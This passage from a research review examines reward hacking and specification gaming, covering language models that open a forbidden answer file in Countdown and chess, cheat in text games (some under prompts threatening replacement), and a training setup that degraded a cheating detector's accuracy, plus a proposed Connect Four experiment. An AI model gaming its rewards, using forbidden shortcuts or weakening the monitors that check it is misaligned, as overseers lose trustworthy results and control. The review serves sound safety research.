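where $d$ is its share of the demonstrations and $m$ its share of the model's outputs. In this experiment, 10 percent of the demonstrations cheated. If 80 percent of the model's outputs are hacks, a hack scores 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and an honest attempt scores 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

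This also shows why it matters how a designer combines the two rewards. Suppose every hack passes the check, while an honest attempt passes 20 percent of the time:

| Training reward | Hack | Honest attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1 | 0.2 |
| Check plus discriminator | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Check times discriminator | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Only multiplying the two rewards favours honest attempts here. In the experiment, adding them also worked less well than multiplying them on Countdown-Code, but the choice made little difference in a bug-fixing task.

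The researchers also tried training on the check alone while penalising changes in the model's word-by-word probabilities. The hack rate stayed above 96 percent at every penalty strength they tried. They point out that a cheating answer can share most of its text with an honest one, so it incurs little penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar weakness in limits on action probabilities.

The experiment shows that changing the training reward can nearly eliminate gaming. But the two rewards differ in content as well as encoding, since a hack earns as much as a solution under the check and usually less under the product. The starting model also makes the difference in gaming unusually large, because Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was one of the two models that learned to hack without any examples in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, and here it had seen demonstrations of cheating.

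### A penalty based on internal activations

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also trained a model on Countdown, but took the extra reward term from inside the model. Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, could solve the problem or open a file containing the target, which the prompt told it not to read. The task reward after $n$ attempts at an answer was

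$$r = 0.8 + \frac{0.2}{n},$$

so a correct first answer earned 1 and a correct second answer 0.9. A failure earned 0. Opening the file cost nothing.

The training method, GRPO, runs the model many times on the same problem and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. With ordinary training, the share of runs in which the model peeked rose from about 15 percent to 100 percent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The exploit was easy to find. If each run has a 15 percent chance of peeking, a group of 32 contains about five runs that peek on average, and has about a 0.5 percent chance of containing none.

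To build the penalty, the researchers looked for a pattern in the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In one version, they compared activations when the untrained model made permitted and prohibited requests. In another, they compared activations for honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. Each comparison gives a direction in activation space, and the further a run's activations lie in that direction, the stronger the sign of cheating. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains that such a score can estimate the log-odds that an output expresses a concept. Under this interpretation, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88 percent.

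Fel and colleagues took the highest score in each run and measured how many standard deviations it lay above or below the group's average. They then subtracted up to 0.4 times this number from the reward. For example, a peeking run that earned 1 and lay 1.5 standard deviations above the average would receive 0.4. An honest run that earned 0.9 and lay half a standard deviation below the average would receive 1.1. The penalty shrinks when the rewards in a group are similar and vanishes when they are all equal. It would therefore be zero in a group where every run peeked and solved the problem at the first attempt.

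The experiment compared these conditions, with three training runs for each method:

- Ordinary training used only the task reward.
- The random-direction control subtracted a score based on an arbitrary direction in the activations.
- Filtering removed runs that had peeked before the program compared rewards.
- The activation penalty used one of three scoring methods. The score came from the model in training, either as a fixed number or with training also able to change the activations directly to lower it, or from a separate model that stayed frozen.

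All three versions of the activation penalty suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and the model solved 96 to 98 percent of problems without peeking by the end. When a random direction was penalised instead, peeking took over as it did in ordinary training, so the activation penalty worked because of what its direction measured. Filtering succeeded in only one of three runs, possibly because it stops rewarding peeking but doesn't penalise it.

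No condition simply subtracted points for opening the forbidden file, although the program could detect this and used it to filter runs. We therefore can't tell whether a penalty based on activations works better than an ordinary handwritten one. The prompt also gave a range containing the target, which was always the lowest number in that range. A model that learned this pattern counted as "honest", although it hadn't learned to work without the hidden answer in the way a designer might want.

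The penalty can itself be gamed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. Potential-based terms are an exception in theory, but this penalty isn't potential-based. When training could change the activations directly, the original detector's accuracy at recognising prohibited requests fell from 98 to 57 percent, where guessing would give 50. With the other two scoring methods, it stayed between 87 and 90 percent. Peeking remained rare in all three cases, so the model did not use the weakened detector to resume it. A newly fitted detector reached 97 to 98 percent accuracy, but a designer who relied on the original would have had a much poorer check on the model's behaviour.

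Another approach is to control where the model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that hacking learned in Countdown-Code ended up entirely in a removable part of the network.

### From Countdown to chess

Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles that none of the models had trained on. The solution was again in a file that the prompt put off limits.

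| Training on Countdown | Peeked at the chess solution | Solved without peeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1% |
| Activation penalty, scored by the model in training | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Activation penalty, scored by a frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

A faulty reward in one game can therefore teach a language model a habit that carries over to another game, and a corrected reward can do the same. Both tasks include a tempting file and a written prohibition, so the transfer may depend on this similarity. A small network trained from scratch on tic-tac-toe has no comparable way to carry a habit into Connect Four, because it has never learned a general idea of a forbidden shortcut and its inputs usually don't fit the other board.

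Outside games, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, mainly with rewards for checkable answers. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with a relative increase of between 32 and 170 percent. But the researchers had no control over the training, and the earlier models sometimes lacked the skill to make progress on a task. The results don't show whether the models had learned exploits from faulty rewards or become better at finding them through reasoning.

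### Rewards stated in words

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested existing models without training them further. They added opportunities to cheat to 21 text games, including Wordle, Tower of Hanoi, Minesweeper and Battleship. Because the researchers planted each opportunity, a program can detect when a model uses it, so no human or other model has to judge the transcript. The program counts every use, even one that doesn't help the model win, so the hack rate can be higher than the rate of successful specification gaming.

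The wording experiments used five models and three of the single-player games. One set of prompts varied how much was at stake. The mildest told the model to win, the next promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and the strongest added that another model would replace it if it failed. These changes had little effect overall, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the stakes were higher. Another set varied the instructions about fair play. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

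Each model played only 30 games under each wording, ten of each kind. A measured rate of 30 percent would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small effects could easily go unnoticed. The prompts also gave no values for a win, a draw or a loss, so the results don't show whether a model would take more risks if told they were worth 3, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and −1.

Difficulty had a clearer effect. Models generally cheated more when the game was harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. They cheated less when the planted answer in Wordle was harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, always used the answer when the prompt told them where it was, and never used it when it was harder to reach. That easiest setting may not measure cheating, since a model might reasonably take the directions as permission.

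Some models also began cheating as they played. When three of them played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The training reward cannot explain this change within a series, because the models' parameters stayed the same.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that forbidding specific exploits reduced gaming in every model they tested except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely gamed its tasks. In one task, the prompt included a statement that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and models often chose it. But a stated reward can look like an instruction, so it isn't always clear whether such a model is gaming the task or trying to do what the user wants.

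Explicit instructions can also fix weak play. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0 and its visible reward from −19.9 to 6.8. Since both rose, the model had probably misunderstood the task originally rather than exploited the reward.

Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes cheated at chess, but they tested already trained models and did not vary the training reward.

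### What carries over to agents trained from scratch?

The prompt experiments provide little evidence about a tic-tac-toe or Connect Four agent that cannot read. A promised reward can affect such an agent only after a program turns the promise into numbers and trains the agent on them.

Two studies of chess vary the numerical reward for language models more directly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes a sparse reward, which is 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, and a dense reward, which is another network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move. These rewards can differ in content. Suppose three moves have winning chances of 70, 69 and 10 percent. Always playing the second-best move earns 0 under the sparse reward and 0.69 under the dense one. Playing the best move one time in ten and the worst otherwise earns, on average, 0.1 under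 the sparse reward and 0.16 under the dense one. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are a hackable pair.

More detailed rewards did not always help. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a model trained on a continuous reward played much worse than one trained on a discrete reward. However, rewarding only the top move made training collapse, probably because rewards were too rare. These results concern playing strength, so they don't show whether continuous or discrete rewards lead to more gaming.

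Damani et al. and Fel et al. measured gaming under different training rewards. Their results support the expectation that an agent trained from scratch will game less if its reward no longer favours the exploit. The results don't show that encoding the same reward content differently changes the amount of gaming, because the successful changes made cheating less rewarding.

Khalifa and colleagues' results probably carry over in a more general form. How often a learner already uses an exploit affects whether training reinforces it. That frequency depends on earlier training and examples for a language model, and mostly on how many moves the exploit takes for an agent that starts with random moves. A Connect Four agent can make an open three by chance within a few moves, so it can start collecting a badly chosen bonus without any knowledge of cheating.

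## How could a board-game experiment isolate the effect of the encoding?

A Connect Four agent trained with a bonus for open threes might give up a forced win, either to collect more bonuses or because it overlooked the winning move. A solver can show that the move was a mistake, but not whether the cause was specification gaming or weak play. An experiment on reward encodings has to distinguish the two, because agents make many mistakes even when their reward is correct.

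### How many mistakes remain with a correct reward?

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Connect Four and Chomp, with the result of the game as the only reward. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it, along with every square below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

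The experiment trained three agents for each game and method and compared 60 games of self-play with a solver. It also trained a second version of each agent with extra guidance from the solver.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Result only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Connect Four | With solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Result only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |
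| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Chomp figures cover only positions that the player to move could win. So in more than half of these positions, the result-only agents made a move that gave their opponent a winning position. Their reward gave them no reason to do this, so it was weak play.

The Connect Four test is stricter because a match requires the fastest win or the slowest loss. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, a move that kept a forced win counts as a mistake because another move would have won sooner. If the designer only cares about winning, the 78.5 percent figure understates how well the agents played.

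The solver labels did not change the reward. The agent's network gives each legal move a probability, and ordinary training pushes these probabilities towards the moves that tree search preferred. The labels add a second training penalty,

$$-\sum_a q(a)\,\ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $q$ puts nearly all its weight on the solver's best moves. If there is one best move and the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. A win still earns the same reward as before, so every policy has the same return. The agents improved while their objective stayed the same, which confirms that many of the original mistakes came from learning.

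Agents without any bonus miss about as many of the solver's moves as agents with a bonus for open threes. An experimenter who tested only the agents with the bonus, and found that they missed a fifth of the solver's moves, could mistake this for evidence of gaming.

### The missing comparison

Three searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no experiment that compares terminal, shaped and learned rewards in one board game with the intended objective held fixed. Such an experiment may exist, since the searches did not cover theses, news or the rest of the web. The closest board-game study in the results is the opposition-game experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, which compares four rewards in play against a perfect player but has no reward fitted to human judgments.

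*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) comes closer in method, though it does not use a board game. The study independently varied three properties of a reward: how often it arrives, how well it matches the true objective, and how complicated it is. It tested two levels of each property in five environments with 15 random seeds, for a total of 600 training runs. The paper reports that frequent rewards lowered the rate of hacking by 18.7 percent and a close match to the objective lowered it by 31.2 percent, while complicated rewards raised it by 9.4 percent.

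Some of the extra "hacking" under rare rewards in the first result may be weak play. The study identified hacking with automatic detectors, and about 23 percent of their alarms in this experiment were false. One detector flags unusual sequences of actions, which an agent that has learned little from rare rewards could also produce. Shihab and colleagues also describe the experiment inconsistently, listing three custom environments in one place and five in another.

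### A proposed experiment

What follows is a proposal, not an account of an experiment that somebody has run. Agents learn Connect Four through self-play, without discounting. The intended objective is to prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, regardless of speed. There are five groups of agents, each with its own reward:

1. Plain result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
2. Potential: the plain result plus changes in a potential. The potential is 0.3 if only the player has an open three, −0.3 if only the opponent has one, and 0 otherwise. It is also 0 once the game ends.
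3. Direct bonus: the plain result plus 0.3 for every move that leaves the player with an open three while the game continues.
4. Learned reward: a network's score for the finished game, fitted to comparisons between pairs of games.
5. Checked learned reward: the same kind of network, with further comparisons until it ranks every win above every draw, and every draw above every loss, in a large set of new games.

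In every group, one player loses whatever the other gains, so the game stays zero-sum. The experimenter fixes the potential before training so that the guarantee for potential-based shaping applies.

For the two learned rewards, a program compares games by their results. It ranks the game with the better result higher and records a tie if the results are the same. This excludes human mistakes and keeps the intended objective the same in every group. The reward network receives only the final board, so it has to infer who won and may learn to rely on something that often accompanies winning, such as discs in the centre column. Checking every possible finished game would take too long, so the test set for the fifth group should include games by agents already trained on the reward, because those agents are likely to reach the boards that it scores wrongly.

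A suitable learning method is the one in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. It trains a network to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each position for the player to move, using

$$V(s) = \max_a\big[R(s,a) - V(s')\big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for move $a$ and $s'$ is the position that the opponent then faces. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. All five rewards fit into $R$ without any change to the method. It is also cheap: a Connect Four run took about two hours on one graphics card, compared with up to two days for AlphaZero, and none of the 20 runs became unstable.

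The groups should differ as little as possible in everything except the reward:

- The experimenter multiplies each reward by a positive number so that returns vary equally widely over the same set of games. The multiplication has to cover the whole reward, since enlarging only the bonus would change the objective.
- Every group gets the same number of positions and network updates. Games played to collect comparisons count towards this budget.
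- Every group gets the same number of attempts at tuning, and the experimenter keeps the settings with the highest proxy return. Choosing by win rate would use the true objective to select agents and could weed out those that game their reward.

### Telling gaming from weak play with a solver

The test uses positions in which the agent can force a win. Böck's table can identify these positions, as can the public tables that *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) uses. If the agent's move keeps the forced win, there is no error to explain, even if another move would have won sooner.

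If the move gives up the forced win, a program plays the position out in two ways, many times each, against the same opponent. In the first, the agent makes its move and carries on. In the second, the solver takes over the agent's side and wins as fast as it can. The move counts as gaming if the first way has a higher average proxy return and a worse average result. Otherwise it counts as weak play. The measure is then

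$$G = \frac{\text{won positions in which the agent games its reward}}{\text{all won positions tested}}.$$

Suppose an agent with the direct bonus can win immediately, for a return of 1. It plays on instead, collects four more bonuses than its opponent and draws. Its proxy return is 1.2, so this is gaming. If it had collected only two more than its opponent, its return would have been 0.6, and passing up the win would have been weak play.

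The opponent could be a solver that makes a random move 10 percent of the time. An agent that gives up a forced win can never beat a perfect opponent, so a test against one would miss gambles that succeed only when the opponent errs. The checked learned reward could encourage such gambles. Suppose it scores one kind of win at 0.6, another at 1 and a draw at 0. It correctly ranks both wins above a draw, but to maximize expected reward, an agent guaranteed the first kind of win should still give it up for a line of play that leads to the second more than 60 percent of the time and otherwise to a draw.

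With the plain result, $G$ must be 0 because no play-out can earn more than the solver's win. It must also be 0 with the potential, because the potential adds the same amount to both ways of playing on. Any other value would indicate a programming error. These two groups are still useful because they show how many wins agents give up through weak play alone.

Before training anything, the experimenter should confirm that the direct bonus can be exploited, much as Osei did with handwritten policies in the cleaning gridworld. For late positions, a program can check this exactly by searching every line of play for the best move under the bonus. With 12 empty cells, the players can fill them in at most about 15 million orders. The search gives the share of positions in which an ideal optimiser would give up a win. If that share is only 4 percent, a $G$ of 3 percent on the same positions means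 that the agents use most of the available exploits.

The choice of test positions also matters. Kong and colleagues' solver-guided Chomp agents made no mistakes in complete games on the 10×11 board, but found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. Testing all groups on one fixed set of positions would make them comparable, and testing each agent on positions from its own games would show whether the problem arises in practice. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* offers a model for the fixed set: 1,500 positions from random play and 1,500 from near-perfect play, balanced by stage of the game and difficulty.

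### How many agents would it take?

The unit of analysis is the training run, because one agent's results on different test positions are not independent evidence about the reward. An agent that happens to discover the open-three exploit during training may use it in hundreds of positions, while another agent trained with the same reward may never find it. Testing more positions measures one agent more precisely, but the experimenter has to train more agents to learn about the reward.

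*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows that a few training runs can mislead. It describes ten runs on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$). If the two groups had used different rewards, a reader could have wrongly attributed the difference to the rewards.

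Suppose that 10 percent of agents game one reward and 20 percent game another, where an agent counts as gaming if its $G$ exceeds a limit set in advance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the experiment needs about 199 independently trained agents per group. With five groups and two hours per run, that is 1,990 hours, or about 83 days on one graphics card. The slowest AlphaZero setting would take more than five years.

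Comparing the average $G$ of each group may need far fewer runs. If the averages are 10 and 20 percent and individual agents typically differ from their group's average by 10 percentage points, about 16 runs per group are enough. But if each agent games its reward either everywhere or nowhere, the number goes back up to about 199. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends measuring the spread in a small pilot, for example with ten seeds, before calculating the number of runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain the calculation for two common statistical tests and warn that it can go wrong when the data do not meet the tests' assumptions. That could happen here, because the distribution of $G$ would be very lopsided if only a few agents found an exploit.

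### What would the results mean?

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The direct bonus leads to gaming, and agents with the potential give up no more wins than those with the plain result | Rewarding progress is safe in itself, and the gaming comes from the changed objective |
| Agents with the potential give up fewer wins than those with the plain result | Earlier feedback reduces weak play |
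| The direct bonus leads to little gaming, although the search found many exploits | The agents did not discover the exploits, and stronger ones might |
| The learned reward leads to more gaming than the checked one | Much of the gaming comes from ranking results wrongly |
| Both learned rewards lead to similar amounts of gaming | The reward encourages bad gambles, or the check missed some errors |

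These comparisons would show which rewards are risky, but they would not fully separate encoding from content, because all the rewards that an agent can game in this experiment set a different objective from the plain result.

A sixth group would solve this problem. Its agents would earn the same bonuses as the third group, but receive them as one sum at the end of the game. Without discounting, every policy has the same return under both rewards, so both set the same faulty objective and allow the same exploits. Agents in both groups would need to see a running total of the bonuses, because the board alone does not show how many a player has earned. If the third group gamed its reward more often than the sixth, the encoding would be responsible. I expect this result, since an immediate bonus makes it easier to learn which moves earn it, but the difference could go the other way.

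### Would the answer hold in other games?

A bonus that is harmless in Connect Four could be dangerous in a game with reversible moves, where an agent can earn it repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 2021 competition for agents playing NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of trying to complete the game. An experimenter could test the effect of reversible moves by repeating the comparison in a small game that has them, such as the opposition game, for which a perfect player already exists.

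Repeating part of the experiment with another learning method would also help, because a reward that works well for one learner can work badly for another. The proposed agents look only one move ahead. A program that searches deeper might find an exploit that they miss, or avoid a bonus that isn't worth the risk.

Hidden information would make the measure harder to use. In Connect Four, the board determines whether a move keeps a forced win. In poker, folding the winning hand can be the right decision given what the player knew. Good play can also require bluffing at random, so the experimenter could not always classify a single move as right or wrong. A solver would have to evaluate the agent's whole policy over all the hands its opponent might hold.
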